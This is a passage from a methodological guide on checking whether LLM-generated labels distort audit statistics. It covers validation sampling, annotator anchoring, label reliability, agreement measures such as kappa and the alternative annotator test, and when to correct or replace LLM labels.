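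These rates probably don't apply directly to an audit today. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested, and no researcher would have chosen many of the keyword comparisons. Baumann and colleagues also treat the human result as correct, so a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as an error even though the evidence has barely changed. But both regressions used the same texts, so an LLM that matched the human labels exactly would have made no errors.

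Human labels helped most, and using 1,000 of them with no LLM labels cut the overall risk to about 20%. Adding LLM labels to the human labels without a correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections brought false positives down towards the intended 5%, but led to many more real differences being missed. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Larger models helped, with diminishing returns, and prompt style made almost no difference after accounting for accuracy.

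### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

The figures above describe unintentional errors, but a researcher who wants a particular result can also try models and prompts until one produces it. Among hypotheses with no significant difference under human labels, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. Where a real difference existed, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even among the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference in 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the chosen prompt can't tell whether it was selected this way, and rerunning it won't help because it will give much the same labels.

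Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. But if the model already exists, a researcher can secretly test a prompt before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole analysis and then running it on the next eligible model released.

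The tests used two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, about 73% of the configurations that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next. In a test registered in advance, six of seven did not.

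However, the threshold for a false result was low. In the diet task, it was 53% of 100 pairs of days, which a model guessing at random would reach about 31% of the time. Some of the "successful" configurations therefore probably reached it by chance, and such results would rarely carry over to another model.

Using a newer model also won't remove a bias that models share. All 19 LLMs that Törnberg tested rated the dialect texts as less professional, so a study comparing the two dialects would probably get the same misleading result with another model. To detect this bias, an auditor needs enough human labels within each group to compare the LLM's error rates between groups.

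## Drawing the validation sample and collecting human labels

The *validation sample* is the set of answers that have both an LLM label and a human label. An auditor uses it to estimate the LLM's error rates, so a poor labeller can look accurate if the sample is badly drawn or the annotators have seen the LLM's labels.

### Drawing the answers

The sample should come from the 10,000 answers in the audit, because error rates from a benchmark or another dataset may not apply to them, as Yang and Wang's two reruns suggest.

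Every answer also needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the auditor leaves out very long answers because they take too long to read, the sample will contain no information about the LLM's errors on them.

A simple random sample, in which every answer is equally likely to be chosen, may contain few of the errors that matter. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied job postings labeled by an LLM. Of these postings, 13% were remote, and the LLM missed 55% of the remote ones. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of those misses.

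*Stratified sampling* deals with this by dividing the answers into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. In the running example, the auditor could divide the answers by the LLM's rating (1–3 or 4–5), the metric's score (above or below the median) and topic (medical or travel), which makes eight strata. This guarantees enough answers to compare the LLM's errors at high and low metric scores, and on each topic. The auditor can take a larger share of the strata where a mistake would change the audit statistic most, provided they then weight each answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

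Suppose the LLM flags 1,000 of the 10,000 answers as unacceptable, and the auditor draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Answers drawn | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of selection | 20% | 2.2% |
| Weight of each drawn answer | 5 | 45 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 140 | 10 |
| Estimated number in the full set | 700 | 450 |

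The weighted estimate is 1,150 unacceptable answers, or 11.5%. The LLM flagged 700 of them and missed 450, so its sensitivity is 61%. Without the weights, the auditor would put the share of unacceptable answers at 37.5% and the LLM's sensitivity at 93%. The estimate of 450 missed answers is rough because it rests on only ten answers, with a 95% interval of about 220 to 810.

For a rank correlation, the weights apply to pairs of answers. A pair's chance of being sampled is roughly the product of its two answers' chances, so a pair with one flagged and one unflagged answer stands for 5 × 45 = 225 pairs, and a pair of unflagged answers stands for about 2,000.

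An auditor who doesn't know where the errors are can start with a small pilot, then draw a second wave mainly from the strata where errors would add most to the uncertainty. An answer with a 2% chance of selection in the pilot and a 10% chance in the second wave has a 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% chance of being selected at least once.

Strata where the pilot finds no errors still need some checking by hand. If n checked answers contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. Farahat's largest stratum held 28,500 postings that the LLM hadn't flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. He checked 336 and none was remote, so up to about 0.9% of the stratum could be remote, or roughly 250 postings. Before the second wave, that limit was 3.3%, or more than 900 postings.

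The auditor should keep any answers used to tune the prompt out of the validation sample. Suppose 20 prompts are all 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. On 100 tuning answers, the best prompt will score about 87% by luck. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but the auditor can't tell how much smaller without fresh answers. The easiest method is to draw a random tuning set first, then draw the validation sample from the rest. If the auditor changes the prompt after seeing the validation results, that sample has become a tuning set, and the auditor must draw another to validate the new prompt.

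### Why checking only flagged answers isn't enough

A common shortcut is to read some of the items the LLM flagged and count how many it got right. That measures precision, but it can't find misses, because they are all among the items the LLM didn't flag.

Farahat shows how much this can matter. He used 35,618 US LinkedIn postings to estimate how much more remote jobs pay, comparing postings in ten groups based on industry, experience level and type of work. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, labelled each posting as remote or not. Employers had also marked whether the job was remote, so every posting had a second label. Farahat then corrected one kind of LLM error at a time to match the employers' labels and reran the regression. The gaps below are in log points, where 0.10 means roughly 10% higher pay.

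| Labels used in the regression | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' labels | 0.150 |
| LLM labels | 0.086 |
| LLM labels with the false positives removed | 0.077 |
| LLM labels with the misses removed | 0.153 |
| LLM labels with as many misses, but chosen at random | 0.128 |

The bias disappeared after removing the misses, but removing the false positives did not reduce it. The last row shows that about two-thirds of the bias came from which postings the LLM missed, and the rest from how many it missed. The LLM tended to catch jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short posting and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so within the same group, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. The LLM therefore left many of the best-paid remote jobs in the comparison group.

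The employers' labels also contain errors. Farahat checked a sample of the postings and found that 86% of the LLM's apparent false positives were remote according to their text, so the third row mostly removes correct flags. Of the apparent misses, only 27% said that the job was remote, while 51% didn't mention where the work took place. No reader could have labelled that 51% correctly from the text, so the table overstates how many of the misses were reading mistakes.

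Farahat also corrected the estimate using labels from 650 postings checked with the salary hidden. The corrected pay gap was about 0.14, close to the employers' figure, but its 95% interval ran from about 0.08 to 0.19. That interval includes the uncorrected estimate of 0.086, so those 650 postings alone wouldn't prove that the LLM's labels had distorted the result.

Misses can do less damage than false positives. Farahat calculates that if 3% of postings are remote and the LLM misses half of them at random, misses do as much damage as false positives only when there are about 33 misses per false positive. But if the missed remote jobs pay more than the caught ones by half the true pay gap, the damage is equal at 1.4 misses per false positive.

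An auditor has to read some unflagged items to find out which case applies. As Farahat points out, Battaglia and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 job postings from San Diego but read only the 26 that their classifier had flagged. They found that nine of the 26 weren't remote, but they didn't check the other 974 for remote jobs the classifier had missed.

### What annotators shouldn't see

Annotators should see the answer and the guidelines, but not the LLM's label or the audited score. If they see the LLM's label first, they may accept it whenever it looks plausible, a tendency called *anchoring*. The validation would then count the LLM's mistakes as correct.

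Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. In the main part, one group of crowd workers labelled excerpts alone, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The 200 excerpts came from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends", described the reasons people gave. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

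| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The 81–87% range covers three ways of showing the suggestions, one of which told workers that the suggestions came from AI. The other two figures in that column are for suggestions shown as plain text. An auditor who used the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones would have concluded that GPT-4 was a much better labeller and found nearly five times as many excerpts that mentioned data as a reason for getting vaccinated.

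The suggestions may have improved some labels by reminding workers of categories they had overlooked. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B agreed only moderately with each other (F1 0.62), while each scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The workers' labels shifted towards the suggestions they saw, and the two models disagreed too often for both to have been as accurate as those scores imply.

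The suggestions also make annotators agree more with one another, so agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Workers also took longer with the suggestions, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues note that domain experts may be less easily swayed than crowd workers, but this experiment didn't test that.

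Seeing the audited score could similarly bias annotators. An annotator who knows that the metric gave an answer 0.91 may hesitate to rate it 2. The ratings would then follow the metric, and τ would be too high even if the LLM reproduced the human ratings perfectly. A later correction couldn't remove this error, because it would treat the human ratings as correct.

Farahat has some evidence of this from his own labels. He labelled 200 postings with the salary visible and later relabelled them with it hidden. His use of the "remote" label rose about three times as steeply with salary when he could see it. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one reader and the interval for the difference barely excludes zero.

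Hiding information from annotators can also remove evidence they need. When Farahat deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, he also deleted the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings, because both were in the same sentence. Hiding only the pay amounts preserved that evidence.

The auditor should also hide which system wrote each answer, remove any mark of the stratum it came from, and shuffle the order. Otherwise, an annotator who receives a batch of 50 flagged answers may guess why they were chosen. Annotators also need to work separately and without an LLM's help.

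### Measuring the noise in human labels

A second independent label for the same answers shows how noisy the human labels are.

Suppose two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.50. If they are equally careful and their errors are unrelated, half of the variation in each annotator's ratings reflects real differences between answers. This share is called *reliability*. Even an LLM that rated every answer's quality perfectly would correlate with one annotator at only the square root of the reliability, or 0.71. Averaging several annotators' ratings raises this limit:

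| Annotators per answer | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The annotators correlate with each other at 0.50, so an LLM that correlates with one of them at 0.50 is about as noisy as a single annotator, if its errors are unrelated to theirs. That may not be good enough when the annotators are very noisy.

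On a fixed budget, collecting more labels per answer means labeling fewer answers. Labeling 400 answers once each gives a more precise estimate of the LLM's average error than labeling 200 twice, but it doesn't show how reliable the human labels are. A reasonable compromise is to get a second label for a random part of the sample, or for all of it if the audit depends on individual verdicts or on the order of pairs.

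Noise in the human labels can also cause a correction to move an estimate away from the truth. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines this for regressions with a label as the explanatory variable, using 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. In these regressions, noise shrinks the estimated slope to the true slope multiplied by the labels' reliability. If the true slope is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.60, human labels give 0.18. Suppose the LLM's labels give 0.24. A method that corrects the LLM's result to match the human one would move it to 0.18, further from the truth, and more validation data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. In the advertising data, the uncorrected LLM estimates were sometimes closer to the reliability-adjusted estimates than the human estimates were, especially for features on which people disagreed most.

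The proposed solution uses a second independent rater as an *instrument*, a variable that helps separate the real differences from the noise. In the simplest version,

slope = covariance of the outcome with the second rater's labels / covariance of the two raters' labels

An ordinary regression would divide by the variance of one rater's labels, which includes that rater's noise. The new calculation instead divides by the covariance between two raters' labels, which leaves out independent noise. With a label variance of 1, the ordinary slope in the example is 0.18/1 = 0.18, and the new slope is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30.

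This correction requires the raters' errors to be unrelated to each other and to anything else that affects the outcome. If both raters have seen the same LLM suggestions, their errors will be related, and the corrected estimate will usually still be too small. The simple version of the correction also overcorrects with yes-or-no labels, because their errors depend on the true label. The correction is most needed when reliability is low, but it is also least precise then, because the auditor divides by a small and uncertain number.

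Farahat's second reader was Claude, so he didn't have two independent sets of human labels. The two readers agreed on 67% to 73% of postings. Most disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote, and he settled them with a written rule. More annotators won't fix an unclear definition, so it is worth having people label a few answers and clarifying the guidelines before drawing the main sample.

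### When people barely agree

A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. shows how confusing agreement figures can be. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade documents that employees wrote with AI help for two tasks, one scored out of 22 and the other out of 20. Pairs of trained raters also graded a sample of the documents, without knowing the LLM's scores or which version of the training the writers had received.

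| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between the human raters | 0.21 |
| Weighted kappa between the LLM and each rater | −0.40 and −0.21 |
| Spearman's ρ between the LLM and the human average, by task | 0.79 and 0.58 |
| LLM's average score minus the human average | +4.9 points |

The negative kappas probably come from a mistake in the calculation or from unusual weights, and the 0.21 may have the same problem. The LLM's leniency is unlikely to explain them. With the usual linear or quadratic weights, a constant difference in level only pulls weighted kappa towards zero when the two sets of scores rise together, as the values of ρ suggest they did.

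The intraclass correlation between the human raters, 0.47, is more useful. If we treat it as the reliability of one rater, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.64, and we shouldn't expect any LLM to correlate with that average at more than about 0.80. The LLM's correlation of 0.79 on the first task is close to that limit. Its ranking of the items looks usable on that task, but the level of its scores doesn't.

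Only 61 of the 96 sampled documents got both human ratings. If raters tend to leave the long or difficult ones unfinished, the rest no longer represent the full set. An auditor should report such gaps by stratum and try to fill them rather than replace the missing items with easier ones.

Agreement figures can also flatter an LLM. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with people on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had five human labels. Over one set of about 10,000 items, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the LLM's label and the human majority. The similarity disappeared when they separated the items by how much people agreed:

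| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between the LLM and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The LLM beat the human agreement figure only on items where people disagreed. That is easy to do, because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any answer, even a random one, matches one of them.

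Part of this pattern comes from the method, because choosing items on which all five people agreed guarantees a human figure of 1.00. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with them too. But the LLM contradicted the unanimous verdict on 11% of these items, and on 20% in a second dataset, which is more than noise in the human labels can easily explain. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy also found that standard metrics can hide the quality of both the labels and the model when experts' ratings of classroom teaching are very unreliable.

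### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Even careful annotators may disagree when they think an answer could reasonably count as either acceptable or unacceptable, because most rating forms accept only one choice. Guerdan and colleagues show that forcing a single rating can make an auditor choose the wrong LLM.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are defensible either way, and people tend to mark them acceptable. One LLM marks all 20 unacceptable and judges the other 80 correctly, so it agrees with people on 80 answers. Another marks the 20 as people do but misjudges eight of the other 80, so it agrees on 92. Based on agreement, the auditor would choose the second LLM, although it is the only one that made real mistakes.

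Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting annotators select every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it when both answers are reasonable. They prove that you can't tell from single-choice labels how many people would have accepted both options unless the form provides for that case. With this information, the company can decide how to treat borderline answers. If people find 50 answers clearly acceptable, 30 clearly unacceptable and 20 defensible either way, the company can report that between 50% and 70% are acceptable.

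Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLMs on rating the toxicity of online comments. With single-choice labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for several defensible ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

However, that reversal depends on an assumption. The annotators had given only one answer per comment, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. In an earlier version of the analysis, with five LLMs, Claude was the best choice when that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best when it was 30% or more. An auditor can avoid this assumption by asking annotators directly whether they would also accept "toxic".

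Clear instructions can also save money. In their simulations, one rating per item on a form that covered the borderline case led to as good a choice of LLM as three per item on a form that didn't.

Some items will stay undecided however the form is designed, because they don't contain the necessary information. Farahat left postings undetermined if they didn't mention where the work took place, then ran the corrected analysis twice, once using the employer's label for them and once counting them all as not remote. The pay gaps were 0.136 and 0.138, so the choice of label for these postings hardly affected his result.

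## Testing whether label errors distort the audit result

Suppose people have rated a random sample of 200 of the chatbot's answers. An auditor can run the audit twice on those answers, once with the human labels and once with the LLM's, and see how much the result changes. This tests for distortion more directly than reporting how often the LLM agrees with the human raters, as many auditors would. Other tests can help explain a change, or give weaker evidence when human labels are scarce.

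### Computing the statistic twice

Say the metric has a τ of 0.19 with the human ratings of the 200 answers and 0.36 with the LLM's ratings. The LLM's labels seem to have raised τ by 0.17. The auditor can put an interval on that difference with a bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 answers at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, keeping each answer's metric score, human rating and LLM rating together.
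2. Compute both values of τ on the drawn answers, leaving out pairs that match an answer with its own copy, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

With a stratified sample, the auditor draws within each stratum and keeps the weights.

The auditor should resample answers rather than pairs, because each of the 200 answers appears in 199 pairs and one odd rating affects many of them. If the 19,900 pairs were independent, the standard error of τ near zero would be 0.007. Without ties, the correct standard error is √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))), or 0.048 for 200 answers, nearly seven times larger. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly recommend resampling whole items when a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, because one misreading can affect several criteria. If several answers come from the same conversation,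 the auditor should resample conversations.

Using the same answers for both values of τ makes the comparison much more precise. An answer that happens to favor the metric under the human ratings usually favors it under the LLM's too, so much of the luck cancels out. When both values are near zero,

standard error of the difference ≈ standard error of τ × √(2(1 − r))

where r is Spearman's correlation between the LLM's ratings and the human ones. The table assumes normally distributed ratings and a pair accuracy of 0.85, which gives an r of about 0.88.

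| Answers | Pairs | Standard error of τ | Of the difference, using two separate samples | Of the difference, using the same answers | Distortion with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.098 | 0.138 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 319,600 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

Two separate samples would need about 1,700 answers each to match the precision of 200 shared ones.

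In the earlier example, the same rate of misordering turned a true τ of 0.20 into 0.38, 0.14 or −0.10. A sample of 200 would almost certainly detect the shifts to 0.38 and −0.10, and would detect the drop to 0.14 about 70% of the time. Random noise at this pair accuracy would lower τ only to 0.18, and the sample would detect that drop about one time in seven.

The auditor should decide beforehand how much distortion is tolerable and accept the labels only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the labels are safe. With 200 answers, undistorted labels would pass about 98% of the time at a limit of 0.10, but only about 15% of the time at a limit of 0.05. Reaching 98% at the stricter limit would take 800 answers.

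Both values should come from the validation sample alone. Replacing 200 LLM labels with human ratings in the full set of 10,000 would change only the 4% of pairs that include one of those answers, so τ would barely move even if the LLM's labels were terrible. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) seems to have this problem. Its LLM judge and a human annotator disagreed on 102 of 521 fields in bibliography entries, and replacing the LLM's labels with the human ones shifted overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. By the study's percentages, those 102 fields are under 0.2% of the total, so the shift could hardly have been larger. A rule-based step had labelled 94% of all fields without the LLM, so even if the LLM's other labels had been wrong as often, the shift could have reached only just over one point. A better check in the same study also supports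 its conclusion, because leaving out every field the LLM had labelled didn't change the ranking of the models.

Noise in the human ratings can also create a difference between the human and LLM τ, because it lowers the human τ. If the metric's true τ with average opinion is 0.20 and each answer has one rating with a reliability of 0.50, the human labels would give a τ of about 0.14 (assuming normally distributed ratings). LLM labels that matched average opinion perfectly would give 0.20, and so would seem to inflate τ by 0.06. A second human rating for part of the sample shows how likely this explanation is.

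### Comparing errors on concordant and discordant pairs

The auditor next needs to determine how much of the difference is attenuation and how much comes from errors related to the metric. This requires the share of concordant pairs that the LLM reverses (e_c) and the share of discordant pairs that it reverses (e_d), counting each pair the LLM ties as half a reversal. The bootstrap above can also give an interval for e_d − e_c.

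In the example with 0.19 and 0.36, the LLM might reverse 5% of the concordant pairs and 28% of the discordant ones, or 14% of all pairs. Attenuation alone would lower τ by about 0.05, but the 23-point gap between e_d and e_c raises it by 0.22. With 200 answers, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so a gap this large is easy to detect.

A gap doesn't prove that the LLM and the metric share a bias, because both may simply find close pairs difficult. In the earlier example, the LLM reversed a random 30% of the close pairs. If a metric got 50% of the close pairs and 70% of the far pairs right, e_c would be 12.5% and e_d about 19% without any shared bias. To rule this out, the auditor can compare e_c and e_d among pairs whose human ratings are one point apart, then among pairs two points apart, and so on. Noisy human ratings can also produce a gap, since the person will have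 gotten some of the "discordant" pairs wrong and the LLM will have gotten them right.

### Looking for where the errors fall

Error rates for different kinds of answers can show what is causing a distortion. To check whether the LLM's errors vary with the metric being audited, the auditor takes answers with the same human rating and compares the LLM's average rating for those with high and low metric scores. If people rated both sets 3, but the LLM averages 3.4 on the high-scoring set and 2.9 on the other, its error (its rating minus the human one) probably rises with the metric score. Using answers with the same human rating keeps the auditor from mistaking a compressed scale, where the LLM uses a narrower range of ratings than people do, for bias.

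The same comparison works for long and short answers. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges' biases as stable preferences for superficial features, such as length, rather than random noise. A preference for length distorts τ only if the metric is also related to length, so the auditor should check for both the preference and the relation. If there are too few human labels for this, the auditor can pad some answers with redundant sentences and have the LLM rate them again. A rise in the ratings would show that the LLM favors longer answers, but not how much this changes τ.

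To test whether label errors distort a gap between groups, an auditor needs to compare the LLM's average error in each group. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares professional and machine-written situation reports. One of its LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 with the human labels on the professional reports but only 0.47 on the machine-written ones. The main judge, from the Gemini family, had kappas of 0.86 and 0.73. With 50 items of each type, some of the drop may be due to chance, and kappa also depends on how common each label is. Even so, the study concludes that its human check supports the Gemini results more than the Luna results.

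An auditor comparing systems needs label error rates for each one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one system's error rates for another can make the comparison favor the wrong system with high apparent confidence.

Errors may also cluster in a few places. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge checked answers against 130 checklist lines, and five lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Reading the errors one by one would quickly reveal such a pattern.

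These comparisons need more data than the overall test because each uses only part of the sample. If the LLM's true error rate is 10% on medical answers and 20% on travel answers, a test with 100 answers of each type has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. The auditor should list the planned comparisons in advance, since about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the error rates were the same.

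### Trying another judge or prompt

An auditor can also repeat the audit with a different LLM or prompt, which needs no human labels. If τ is 0.36 with one LLM and 0.10 with another, label errors from at least one of them are distorting the result. If both give 0.36, the labels may be accurate, or both LLMs may be making the same mistakes.

Suppose two LLMs each misjudge whether an answer is acceptable 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, both LLMs will be wrong on only 3% of the answers they agree on. With the error correlation of 0.56 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among top frontier judges, the figure would be about 11%, so their agreement would rule out few of the errors.

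Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that treats judges' votes as independent can get a constant share of labels wrong however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. This happens when the judges sometimes lean the wrong way together and the method counts their agreement as strong evidence. A method that models the dependence can recover the right labels in those cases, but it has to know or estimate how the judges' errors are related.

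*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a page by the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which fourteen LLMs checked feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the fourteen accepted nearly all the feedback, right or wrong. Even the smallest amount of human calibration data tested gave more accurate results than any way of combining the LLMs' judgments.

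LLMs may also agree where people don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners of Thai bar-exam essays split two to one on three contested gradings. Of 26 LLMs, 22 sided with the majority and only one came close to the third examiner. The sample is tiny, but an auditor who asked only LLMs would have seen little sign of a dispute.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring instructions without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with human raters. Changing the judge is therefore a good way to find a problem with the labels, but getting the same audit result from another judge is only weak evidence that there is none.

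### What the common acceptance tests establish

Many studies skip these comparisons and accept an LLM once its agreement with people passes a threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, requires a minimum correlation with human scores, then a kappa within one standard deviation of the human annotators' average. Such a test can screen out clearly unsuitable judges, but the result depends heavily on which statistic the auditor picks.

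Raw agreement looks high when one label is much more common than the others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. An agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but its figures imply chance agreement of around 70%, which with two labels would mean that one was much more common than the other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, so raw agreement also varies widely from task to task.

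Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another on 97.6% of labels in one category, but kappa was only 0.32 because almost every label was the same. A strict kappa threshold would have excluded the category with the cleanest labels.

Neither statistic replaces checking rare cases. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge matched the human label on 102 of 105 responses by calling every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that tests grammar. LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the LLMs found only 9% to 20% of the rare pairs the check was supposed to catch, while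 a single person found 47%.

The counts of agreement and disagreement that Rao and Callison-Burch recommend would expose such misses. They also want authors to say how they combined results across criteria. In one of their examples, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. Averaging the two gives 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85. For ratings on an ordered scale, they recommend weighted kappa. If every label for a criterion is the same, they recommend marking that criterion as not applicable instead of silently dropping it.

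The *alternative annotator test* avoids a fixed threshold by comparing the LLM with individual people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how closely the LLM's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how closely the left-out person's does.
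2. Compute the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count in both shares.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the LLM's lower cost: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
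4. Repeat this for every annotator, and adjust the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
5. Pass the LLM if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, if an LLM scores 0.75 and an expert scores 0.85, the LLM needs to beat 0.65, and it will pass with enough items. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and at least one LLM passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompt.

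The original test needs the same annotators to label all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls too far. The default allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so if the human panel's agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56. LLMs passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because choosing the best of several prompts on the same items partly selects for luck.

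### Why passing doesn't certify an audit statistic

None of these acceptance tests uses the audited score, so they can't show whether the LLM's errors are related to it. An LLM can agree with people slightly better than they agree with one another and still distort τ. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.50, and the metric's true τ with average opinion is 0.20. Suppose also that an LLM's errors are as large as one person's but correlate positively with the metric, which explains 9% of their variance. With normally distributed ratings, the LLM would correlate with each person at 0.52, but its labels would give a τ of 0.27, compared with 0.14 from one person's labels.

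Labels can also pass the test while being nearly useless for ranking. In one dataset Calderon and colleagues used, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s and passed on that aspect, while LLMs that used the rest of the scale more often did worse. Across the four aspects in that dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Labels that are almost all the same can't rank many answers. Calderon and colleagues argue that matching the experts' distribution is a real form of agreement that correlations miss, which may be true for someone who needs typical labels. They also offer a correction for unbalanced labels and a version of the test that compares ranks.

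These tests do have strengths. They measure the LLM against what another annotator would have provided, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. They are also useful for datasets that other researchers will analyse in unpredictable ways, because there is no single statistic to test. Omar and colleagues also have some direct evidence that a pass means accurate labels. On images with known answers, nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because an LLM that guesses at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

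Very high agreement with human labels protects a rank correlation. By the earlier bound, LLM ties and reversals can shift the correlation by at most 0.05 when pair accuracy is 0.975, but few LLMs come close to that accuracy on subjective ratings. No comparison with human labels, including the paired comparison, can detect a bias that the people and the LLM share.

### Choosing what to do with the labels

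If the LLM's labels distort the result, the auditor can use the human labels to correct it, or drop the LLM's labels and rely on the human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the LLM must be accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone.

| What the validation sample shows | What to do |
|---|---|
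| The whole interval for the difference is within the limit set in advance | Use the LLM labels as they are, and report the interval |
| The difference is clearly beyond the limit, but the LLM's labels follow the human ones fairly well | Correct the statistic |
| The interval is too wide to tell | Correct the statistic, or collect more human labels and test again |
| Error rates differ between the groups or systems being compared | Correct each group or system with its own human labels |
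| The LLM's labels barely follow the human ones | Label by hand |
| The human labels already answer the question precisely enough | Use the human labels alone |
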